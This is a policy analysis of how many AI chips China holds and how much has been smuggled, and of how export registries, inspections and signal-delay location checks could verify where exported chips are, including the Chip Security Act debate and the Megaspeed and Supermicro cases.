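| China's balance, end of 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|
| Made in China: Huawei, 2024 and 2025 | 710,000 |
| Made in China: Cambricon, 2024 and 2025 | 35,000 |
| Official Nvidia imports since 2022 | 400,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia imports, median estimate | 660,000 |
| Exports | close to 0 |
| Total, before retirements | about 1.8 million |

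Without the smuggled chips, China has 1.15 million H100e, or nearly 6% of a world total of 20 million. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of "just over 5%" for Chinese ownership. Including the smuggled chips raises the share to about 9%. A small number of AMD chips would raise both shares slightly.

The figures for Huawei are the least certain of those for domestic production. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated 200,000 of Huawei's older 910B chips and 600,000 of the newer 910C, or about 530,000 H100e. It relied on the research firm SemiAnalysis, which had published the most detail. The investment firm Bernstein had estimated 350,000 of each, which would be about 390,000 H100e at the same conversion rates. The US Commerce Department's figure was only 200,000 chips in total, or at most about 150,000 H100e.

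Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of "Chinese-made." The Commerce Department may have included only chips whose whole supply chain is in China, and until recently Huawei depended on TSMC in Taiwan for much of its silicon and on foreign suppliers for memory. Either definition is reasonable, but recording a finished chip as domestic production and the silicon inside it as an import would count the same chip twice.

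Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei sold everything it made, which may be wrong. If China's real production were only a third of the figures in the table, the world total would fall by about 2%, but China's total would fall by more than a quarter. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Rough numbers for Chinese production are therefore good enough for a world coverage target, but anyone measuring coverage inside China needs much better ones.

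### Following imports through customs

The ownership of chips is not a reliable guide to where they are, because the big American companies build data centres in many countries. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a third database that tries to locate the chips, using customs records from around the world and data on domestic production. It estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for the rest of the world.

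The customs estimate of the Chinese share is close to the 9% in the worked example, which comes mostly from company accounts and analysts' reports. This is encouraging, because two such different methods could have disagreed by much more. The figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because the customs estimate runs to a later date and counts chips in the country, while most of the worked example counts chips that Chinese companies bought.

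Customs officials record the value of goods under broad product codes, not the number of specific chips such as H100s. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* uses a code that covers processors of every kind, including those in household appliances. World imports under that code fell from $356 billion in 2022 to $304 billion in 2023, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue tripled from $15.0 billion to $47.5 billion over roughly the same period. Using the code to measure AI chips would therefore have shown a decline during a boom.

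AI chips also often cross borders inside complete servers, under different customs codes. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that the US imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026. Converting that value into a number of chips requires assuming a price. Estimates for one popular Blackwell server range from $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, so the imports could amount to between 2.9 million and 4.0 million chips. Both figures assume that all the money was spent on that server, but some of it certainly went on ordinary servers.

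Subtracting exports creates further problems. Hong Kong and Singapore are among the largest importers of processors, and Hong Kong in particular re-exports much of what it receives, like the trading hub in the first example. The importing and exporting countries' records also don't always match. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

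### Counting data centres one by one

The alternative is to start from the buildings that house the chips. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues did this in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), compiling a list of about 500 AI supercomputers from public sources. They compared the chips on the list with estimates of total sales and of what large companies owned, and estimated that the list covered 10% to 20% of the world's capacity as of March 2025. The list covered a larger share of H100s than of Google's TPUs, which Google has little reason to publicise.

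Coverage also varied by country. A Federal Reserve (2026) chart of AI clusters, which draws on Epoch's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little. Dividing the American total by the Chinese one would therefore exaggerate the American lead.

Epoch AI's newer database concentrates on the largest sites. It counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 km apart. Researchers find the sites through news reports, company announcements and earlier lists, then estimate their power and computing capacity from satellite images and building permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that the images are valuable because permits and company statements aren't reliable enough alone.

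Satellite images don't show how many chips are inside a data center. Epoch AI generally gives its site estimates an 80% interval that extends a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so a site listed at 400,000 H100e could plausibly have between 270,000 and 600,000.

The first version of the database covered 13 large American sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that these contained about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, or around 15% of the roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. This was about as large a share as the earlier list of 500 systems had covered, which shows how concentrated the capacity had become. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

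These percentages depend on the sales total, so any error in that total affects them too. For example, when Epoch estimated that the two Amazon sites held 1.3 million of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, their share was 52%. Epoch later lowered its estimate for the sites to about a million, but their share rose to 74% because Amazon's disclosure had led Epoch to cut the total to 1.4 million.

### Reconciling the two totals

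The 13 sites are the easiest to reconcile with the world total, because both figures were published together in late 2025. About 12.5 million H100-equivalents were outside these sites, and the estimates above account for roughly half of them.

| Late 2025 | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Delivered worldwide | 15.0 |
| Less: outside the US (28%) | 4.2 |
| Less: retired, if US owners had scrapped everything over three years old | 0.3 |
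| Less: delivered to the US but not yet running | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| Less: at the 13 sites | 2.5 |
| Left over, at other American sites | 5.2 to 6.8 |

**Chips outside the US.** The 13 sites are all in the US, so Chinese-made chips and all chips exported to other countries are subtracted first. This row relies on customs data, which has the problems described above, and assumes that an average for 2022 to 2026 also fits late 2025. If the American share were 65%, the remainder would be about 0.9 million smaller.

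**Chips in transit or storage.** A chip may go from Nvidia to a server assembler, then to a warehouse, and then wait for a building with enough power. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave took about a quarter to get new chips running in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of the year. Because capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, the last five weeks of deliveries make up 11% of all the capacity ever delivered, and the last quarter's make up 26%. The share in storage at CoreWeave was closer to the lower figure. Based on its own accounts, it had an estimated 71,000 H100e in storage at the end of 2025, about 8% of its fleet.

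**Other American sites.** The leftover 5.2 to 6.8 million H100e is over a third of the world total at the time. Small sites, such as university clusters and server rooms, probably account for only part of it, because five companies own most of the world's capacity and build on a large scale. The rapid rise to 44% also suggests that many of the missing chips were at big sites that Epoch hadn't yet studied, although some of the 86 are new since then. This is fairly good news for a regulator, since big sites are much easier to find than small ones.

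If all 13 site estimates were wrong in the same direction by a factor of 1.5, the sites would hold either 1.7 million or 3.8 million H100e. This error alone could change the leftover amount by more than a million H100e.

The choice of precision explains almost none of this gap. Epoch AI now converts chips to H100e by their speed with 8-bit numbers, whereas its earlier estimates of company holdings used 16-bit numbers, as does the Federal Reserve's chart. The result is about the same either way for most chips, but Cambricon's main chip counts as 0.26 H100e at 8 bits and about 0.35 at 16. A registry that counted all of these Cambricon chips at the 16-bit rate and divided by a total at the 8-bit rate would report coverage of about 135%.

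The delay before installation also limits how many chips a count of sites can find. Growth has slowed to about 2.6-fold a year, so chips still waiting to be switched on now make up roughly 9% to 21% of the capacity delivered. Even a perfect list of every running data centre would therefore cover only 79% to 91% of the chips sold. To account for 95% of them, a regulator would have to inspect warehouses as well, or exclude chips delivered in the last few months from the total.

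## Checking that exported chips are where the records say

Analysts can use sales and customs data to estimate that a country holds, say, 100,000 advanced chips, but not to confirm that a particular chip is in the building its buyer named. Confirming a chip's location requires a record of that chip and an independent check that the record is correct.

### What export licences record

A company applying for a licence to export chips tells BIS which chips it is sending, how many, who will use them and where. BIS knows much less about what happens after the first shipment, because the chip's designer often sells to a middleman. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes chips passing through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach the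 end user. He says each sale is an opportunity for smuggling.

American rules also cover these later movements. Sending a chip on to another country is a re-export, and passing it to a new owner in the same country is an in-country transfer. An in-country transfer crosses no border, so customs has no record of it. BIS's records still show the old owner unless one of the parties tells BIS about the transfer.

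Some exports have not needed a licence. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes an exception that let each firm in a partly restricted country receive up to 1,700 H100s a year without one, with no limit per country. Nineteen front companies could have collected 32,300 chips that way, enough to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months. The exception was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration was working to replace in May 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

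BIS looks for diverted chips using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' admissions of their own violations, and end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether it still has the goods. Feldgoise thinks these methods can at best break up large smuggling rings and can't realistically stop all smuggling. They also can't show what share of exported chips is accounted for, because BIS mostly checks chips that someone already has reason to suspect.

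### A registry of individual chips

A chip registry would track every chip from manufacture to disposal. No country seems to have a complete one, but several proposals cover parts of the design. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) suggested that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. That would give BIS most of the information it needs for a registry.

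A useful entry would contain at least:

- the chip's identity and model, so that analysts can convert the total into H100e
- its owner and declared site
- its status, such as in transit, in storage, running, under repair or scrapped
- the date and method of the last check

The last item is easy to leave out, but without it, a chip that an inspector saw last week looks the same as one that nobody has seen for three years, and both count as "verified".

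**Identity.** A serial number is weak proof of identity, because anyone can copy it from a label. A secret cryptographic key inside the chip is harder to copy. The chip signs a message with the key, and the registry checks the signature without needing the key itself. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by a hardware fingerprint instead, and their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests. It is hard to say how well this would work on millions of chips, because a method that confused only one chip in 10,000 would still get 400 wrong in a registry of four million.

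The simplest rule for tracking chip transfers is that the seller reports each sale. This works until the chip reaches a smuggler, who won't report anything. A stricter rule would keep the seller responsible until the buyer confirms receipt, which gives the seller a reason to find out who the buyer is. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting any that are elsewhere, however often they change hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. The duty to report a missing chip would then never pass to whoever diverted it. The central body would still depend on honest owners to tell it about ordinary resales, though. If a cloud company sells 400 of its 1,000 chips to a start-up and neither reports it, an inspector will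 find 400 chips missing, just as if they had been smuggled.

When an owner declares a chip scrapped, it drops out of the total used to calculate coverage, so a false scrapping claim is the most convenient way to hide a missing chip. If a registry lists 100,000 chips and inspectors have confirmed 90,000, coverage is 90%. If owners then declare 5,000 of the missing chips scrapped, coverage rises to about 95% although inspectors have found no more chips. A registry can guard against this by keeping each chip in the total until it receives the dead hardware or a recycler's certificate. Warranty repairs need similar treatment because the replacement has a new identity and the faulty chip may still work well enough to sell.

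### Inspections and video

The most direct check is to visit the site and compare the machines with the registry. Ideally, an inspector would run software on the servers as well as read their labels, since labels can end up on the wrong machines. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, surveys checks that could be in place within about a year. It rates on-site inspections as effective but so demanding of staff time that they are best kept for high-risk exports.

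The amount of work depends largely on how scattered the chips are. About 18% of the world's AI compute, or roughly 3.6 million H100e, was outside both the US and China at the end of 2025. Suppose all of it is H100s and one inspector can check 500 a day, or about 63 servers with eight chips each. Checking every chip once would take 7,200 working days, or a year's work for about 33 people, which is manageable. But if 5% of the chips are in 3,000 small server rooms, and each visit takes two days including travel, those visits alone would take 6,000 days, nearly as long as checking the other 95%. All the results would also start going out of date as soon as the inspectors left.

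BIS is poorly equipped even for this, with outdated technology and a small budget as of July 2026, according to Avellar. The administration has requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar thinks would still leave a shortage. That would buy 15,000 H100s at $30,000 each, and it has to cover BIS's work on every other kind of controlled good. By comparison, one alleged scheme involved $2.5 billion of servers, according to Fortune (2026). Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over it in March 2026, and the co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

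Exporters or independent auditors could make some of the visits. An exporter has the access and the technical knowledge, but it may be reluctant to find that a good customer is breaking the law. Independent auditors have less of a conflict of interest, but BIS has no system for accrediting them yet.

Remote video costs less. The owner walks through the data centre with a camera while an auditor says where to point it. Avellar warns that owners could stage such a tour or use AI to generate the footage. An auditor can make this harder by asking without warning to see a particular server's serial number, but that may stop working as generated video improves. Video seems reasonable for following up a minor discrepancy, but it is weak evidence for moving 50,000 chips from "reported" to "verified".

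### Measuring distance by signal delay

A third method uses the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and this one has to go there and back:

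greatest possible distance = (300 km per millisecond × round-trip time) ÷ 2

Suppose a buyer declares that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark there gets its reply in 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 km away. A reply from Hainan, China's southern island province, about 1,950 km from Singapore, would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip can't be there or in mainland China, which is farther away. Signals in optical fibre travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, so in practice the chip is at most about 400 km away.

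Delay can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A slow network, a roundabout cable or a busy processor all lengthen the reply, so an honest owner may fail a test through bad luck. Landmarks should therefore send many signals and keep the fastest reply. A smuggler cannot make a distant chip reply sooner, even by forwarding the signal through a computer in Singapore, because the signal still has to travel to the chip and back. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which introduced the idea, pointed out that this is its main advantage over satellite positioning, which is more precise but easier to fake.

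The method is much better at ruling out countries than at confirming addresses. A reply within 4 milliseconds can't show whether a chip is in Singapore or in Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait. Additional landmarks narrow the area, but ordinary network delays still make the location imprecise. Ruling out China is hardest for sites near its border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the border, so a landmark there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out a chip on the Chinese side. Signal delay alone therefore can't meet a target of "95% of exported chips confirmed at their declared site", but "95% confirmed outside China" may be achievable.

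The method has two more serious weaknesses. First, someone who extracts a chip's key can put it on a cheap computer in Singapore, which can then answer promptly for the chip while it runs in Shenzhen. Second, a chip can answer only when it is switched on and connected. Avellar notes that the method reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored, and a smuggler can also hide a chip by unplugging the network cable.

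The chips that don't respond therefore matter most. Suppose a registry lists 100,000 exported chips, and 85,000 of them respond in a given month from close enough to rule out their being in China. The other 15,000 include new chips in warehouses, broken chips, chips in machines kept offline for security, and any that have been smuggled. Verified coverage is 85%, and nobody knows how many of the remaining chips have a legitimate reason for not responding. Chips awaiting installation, an estimated 9% to 21% of delivered capacity, could explain the whole gap.

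One partial remedy, described in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, is for systems sold to the same customer to check regularly that they are still near each other. These checks establish only that the machines are together, not where they are, but a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. An inspector who had confirmed the address of a few machines could then have some confidence in the location of the others. This might suit data centres that refuse to answer signals from outside.

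### How CSET and IAPS compare the methods

CSET judged location-checking methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It considered physical inspections, video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, including satellite positioning and inferring a chip's location from the networks it connects to. Only physical inspections and measuring signal delay, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

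The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated how many diverted chips each of the two methods that passed would detect per dollar. Inspections did not beat pings in any of them. This strongly supports pings if the scenarios cover the real possibilities. But the researchers had to assume how often smugglers would defeat a compulsory ping system, because nobody has run one across several countries. Inspections, by contrast, have a long record in other fields, and their weaknesses are known.

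CSET therefore recommends a central ping-based system, with inspectors following up on the leads it produces. A third party certified by BIS would run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET expects the cost to be "feasible but non-trivial".

IAPS's early paper estimated that software for measuring delay would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A later IAPS estimate, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, was 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Even the highest figure is only about $3.50 a year for each H100e outside the US and China. The servers would probably cost less than the other work, which includes writing and securing the software, helping owners whose chips fail the test, and investigating chips that don't respond. If 1% of a million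 chips that hadn't been smuggled stopped responding each month, investigators would have 10,000 cases a month to explain in addition to any smuggled chips, although many of those cases would share a site and a cause.

The CSET report makes a recommendation but is unusually cautious. It says location verification has shortcomings that limit its net value and have received too little attention. The benefits it identifies are leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers, but Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling those costs would deter "unknowable". A regulator should therefore probably not count on location verification to reduce the number of missing chips by any particular amount.

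Avellar similarly concludes that signal delay should be the first check, followed by video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Avellar and CSET disagree mainly about video, which CSET rejects for now and Avellar keeps as a cheaper option despite the risk of fakery. The IAPS report also covers checks on who the buyer is and whether the declared use fits the buyer's business, which matter because a chip can be in the right place and still serve the wrong customer.

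The two reports also differ on who should choose the verification method. CSET would first let companies use any method that meets its criteria, then have BIS mandate the best ones after a testing period. This is a sensible way to learn what works, but it makes the early coverage figures hard to interpret, because "verified" could mean a visit to the building for one exporter and a reply from within 600 km for another. The registry should keep separate totals for each method.

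### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn some of this into law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group in the House, including the Illinois Democrat Bill Foster, introduced a companion bill days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main provisions. Rehman is a blogger who admits having no legal experience, so the quotations are more reliable than the legal interpretation.

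The bill would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and the definition includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations and pings. An attestation is only the company's word, so if the Commerce Department accepted attestations, every exported chip could comply without anyone having verified its location.

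The mechanism's purpose also narrowed as the bill developed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July 2025, called for mechanisms that "implement location verification". The March 2026 version calls for reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", and only "to the maximum extent practicable". A chip that moves from its declared site in Malaysia to an undeclared one in Thailand could pass that check. The narrower requirement fits what signal delay can do, but it would leave the registry with the wrong address.

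The deadlines have slipped too:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Require reports of failed checks | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Require stronger mechanisms | Commerce "shall" | Commerce "may", within 2 years of the assessment |

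If the bill became law in December 2026, the department would have until December 2027 to start the first checks and until the end of 2030 to start the stronger ones, though it could move faster. Rehman blames industry pressure for the delays, which is a plausible guess.

The text seems to apply to chips as they are exported or change hands, so chips already abroad could stay outside the system as long as they keep the same owner. If computing capacity abroad grows 2.6-fold a year, chips from before the start date would make up 1 ÷ 2.6, or 38%, of the total a year later. Even with perfect compliance, the system would then cover only 62% of capacity, rising to about 85% after two years. Updating the software on older chips could close much of this gap if their owners cooperated.

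Under the reporting duty, companies would have to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still *fails to confirm* that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. A chip that stops responding would therefore trigger a report, so a smuggler couldn't evade the rule just by disconnecting it.

But reports of failures alone don't give a coverage figure. If BIS receives 3,000 of them, it also needs to know whether they come from a total of 10,000 chips or a million. The bill would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user, which would supply that total. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory. For measuring coverage, this is probably the most important change Congress could make to the bill.

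Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so owners could move incriminating hardware before the inspectors arrive. The objection is strongest for small lots. A few dozen servers fit in a lorry, but moving 30,000 chips out of a data centre would take weeks and leave the building conspicuously empty. An owner could also borrow servers to fill the racks for the day, but checking the identities of the chips as well as their number should catch that.

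Supporters in Congress have tried to pass the Act as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the plan to add three export-control measures to the bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed the chip bills on 3 December 2026, according to a Politico report quoted in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed, after House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the measures. The text of the defence bill was due within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances are good, though the final wording could differ from the committee's.

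### The argument over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations have also asked for validation "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at global scale without deploying it. It adds that prototypes already work on H100s. This is a good reply to the demand for global validation but a weaker one to the "untested" objection, because a prototype on a cooperative owner's machines has not had to withstand a smuggler's attempts to defeat it.

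Nvidia's private view may be more favourable than its association's. In an interview with MIT Technology Review in November 2026, Foster said that Nvidia representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster admitted that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. This is weak evidence by itself because it rests on a cosponsor's memory of a private conversation.

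Nvidia's products make the account more believable. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring chips across data centres, and confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Two sources told Reuters in 2025 that Google already tracks its own AI chips for security.

Both examples involve owners who want to know where their chips are. Fleet Intelligence is optional software, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, so a smuggler would not install it. Nvidia could be right that it can build the feature, and the association could still have a point about whether it would work against people determined to defeat it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raised the same problem with the 2025 draft, which did not specify how to verify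 a location if someone had compromised the chip's secure hardware, or what would happen to users who sent false signals.

There is also dispute over how long the work would take. Major changes to a chip's design usually need two or three years, which would make a one-year deadline unrealistic. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that also funds Transformer's publisher, replied that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already inside the processors. If so, the job is mostly software work, and IAPS estimates it could take as little as six months.

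Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects on different grounds, arguing that real-time tracking would need infrastructure and international cooperation that don't exist. That objection looks weaker now that CSET has estimated the cost of a system and found it feasible. The article also points out that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, a limitation that better location checks won't remove.

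Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, which the system would verify before a chip could connect. A chip that dropped out of the registry would lose much of its value to a smuggler, so owners would have a strong reason to keep their entries current. They would also have to trust that a foreign government, or a hacker who broke into the licensing system, would never switch off their data centre.

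## Estimating how many chips have been smuggled

No government has yet checked the locations of exported chips at scale, so any figure for the number smuggled into China is an estimate. The estimate matters for a coverage target because smuggled chips count toward the total but rarely appear in anyone's declarations.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up 660,000 H100e, more than a third of China's capacity at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Legal imports and Chinese-made chips add up to about 1.15 million H100e, so a register that listed all of those and no smuggled chips would cover between 42% and 80% of China's capacity.

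The smuggling estimate also affects which targets for exported chips can be met. About 3.6 million H100e were outside both the US and China at the end of 2025. If exporters had declared that all the smuggled chips were going to those other countries, roughly 15% of the capacity declared for them would be missing. Even at the low end of the interval, about 7% would be missing, so a 95% target could not be met.

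### The listed cases

Epoch AI starts from 12 alleged smuggling cases in 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and press investigations. It leaves out attempts known to have failed.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 39% |
| Ten others | 27,000 | 30,000 | 11% |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 | 100% |

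Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the chips on the list, so the total depends heavily on what happened in those two. The ten smaller cases range from six chips, in a case involving a college student, to about 10,000.

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that employees of the American server maker diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company, which sent most of them to China. The co-founder charged in the case has pleaded not guilty. In the indictment, prosecutors argue that the front company could not have stored or used so many servers, but they give a specific figure only for $510 million worth sent to China in April and May 2025, about a fifth of the total. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion reached China, which seems fair if prosecutors are right that most of the servers went there.

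The case also shows how out of date a list of public cases can be. BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public. Anyone who estimated smuggling from public cases in the meantime would have missed this one, which now makes up half the list.

### The gap in Megaspeed's stock

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in data centres across Southeast Asia. The suspicion against it comes partly from a stock check, which compares the chips a company has received with the chips that someone can find:

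chips received − chips found = chips unexplained

The customs figures come from a Bloomberg investigation, summarised on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Malaysian and Indonesian records show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports, unexplained.

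A chip missing from such a count isn't necessarily in China; it could be in storage, for example. A letter from Senator Cotton's office in October 2025 mentions US officials finding controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Across the industry, an estimated 9% to 21% of delivered capacity is waiting to be switched on. Even 21% of Megaspeed's imports would be about 29,000 chips, leaving 21,000 unexplained, though a company growing that fast may have had a larger share than usual in storage.

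Some chips may also have arrived after Nvidia finished counting. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off in 2025, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). At Megaspeed's average import price of about $34,000 per chip, that would be about 23,000 chips. If they all arrived after the count and before the end of November, they would explain nearly half the gap.

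A mismatch in definitions is less likely. Nvidia sometimes counts a Blackwell chip as two GPUs, which could inflate one side of the comparison. But $34,000 is roughly the price of a whole chip, so the customs total probably counts each chip once.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed, but they mentioned 17 defendants charged in six other chip-smuggling investigations.

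Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026), it calls its business "legitimate and lawful" and says it has cooperated with BIS inspections. It has also hired outside lawyers to investigate. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a December 2025 statement by Megaspeed that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. Nvidia says the claims were "debunked" in 2025. Singapore's own investigation found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed a crime.

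The inspections evidently did not satisfy BIS, which moved on 23 November 2026 to add Megaspeed and six other companies, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Alibaba called its subsidiary's listing "erroneous" and denied diverting chips, according to Liang's *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (2026).

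Documents that Reuters reviewed record $13.3 billion of contracts for Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025, nearly three times the value of the imports. That total includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, and the documents do not show hardware reaching China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*). Treating the contracts as chips received could therefore overstate the gap by counting some chips several times and including others that never arrived.

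Outsiders can't explain the 37%, and anywhere from none to all of it could have reached China. Epoch AI accordingly lets the number of diverted chips vary from zero to 50,000.

### From the listed cases to a total

To get from the known cases to all smuggling, Epoch AI has to remove what didn't happen and add what nobody noticed. In simplified form:

total smuggled = (listed chips × share that really reached China) ÷ share of smuggling detected

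It uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for each uncertain input many times over and reports the spread of the results. A calculation with middle values gives a good idea of how it works:

1. If three-quarters of the Supermicro servers reached China, that case contributes 106,000 H100e.
2. If half the missing Megaspeed chips did, they contribute 55,500.
3. With 30,000 from the other ten cases, the sum is about 191,000.
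4. Epoch assumes that about 80% of what the allegations report is accurate, which reduces the sum to 153,000.
5. If these cases are 25% of all smuggling, the total is 612,000.

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000, so this shortcut is about 15% too high.

The discounts in the first four steps are necessary because allegations often describe what smugglers tried to do. The Wire China reports on a ring that sought around 7,000 chips, and one man involved, Alan Hao Hsu, has pleaded guilty. Epoch appears to list the same case at 1,776 chips, the number believed to have reached China according to a plea deal. Using the attempted number would have made the case about four times as large.

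Changing one input at a time, with the others left at their middle values, shows how much each contributes to the uncertainty:

| Input | Range | Total smuggled, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Share of smuggling detected | 80% down to 10% | 191,000 to 1,530,000 |
| Missing Megaspeed chips that reached China | none to all | 434,000 to 790,000 |
| Accuracy of the allegations | 61% to 94% | 467,000 to 719,000 |
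| Supermicro servers that reached China | half to all | 499,000 to 725,000 |

Varying the detection rate changes the estimated total by a factor of eight, while no other input changes it by as much as a factor of two. Varying it alone produces almost the same range as the simulation's 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million chips. Knowing exactly what happened at Supermicro and Megaspeed would hardly narrow that range.

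The detection rate is also the input with the least evidence. Epoch AI gives a range of 10–80% in its main text and 10–60% in a note, with a median of about 25% in both. The difference affects only the low end of the smuggling estimate, which would be 255,000 H100e at a 60% detection rate instead of 191,000 at 80%. Epoch based the median partly on estimates that the authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It considers these closer comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves some financial fraud. It also assumes a higher detection rate than for some other illicit flows because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier transactions.

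The comparison with tax evasion is reasonable, but a tax authority can audit randomly chosen taxpayers to find out what its ordinary checks miss, and nobody has done the equivalent for chips. The detection rate is a coverage figure, the share of smuggled chips that appear in public cases, and its value in this calculation is an assumption.

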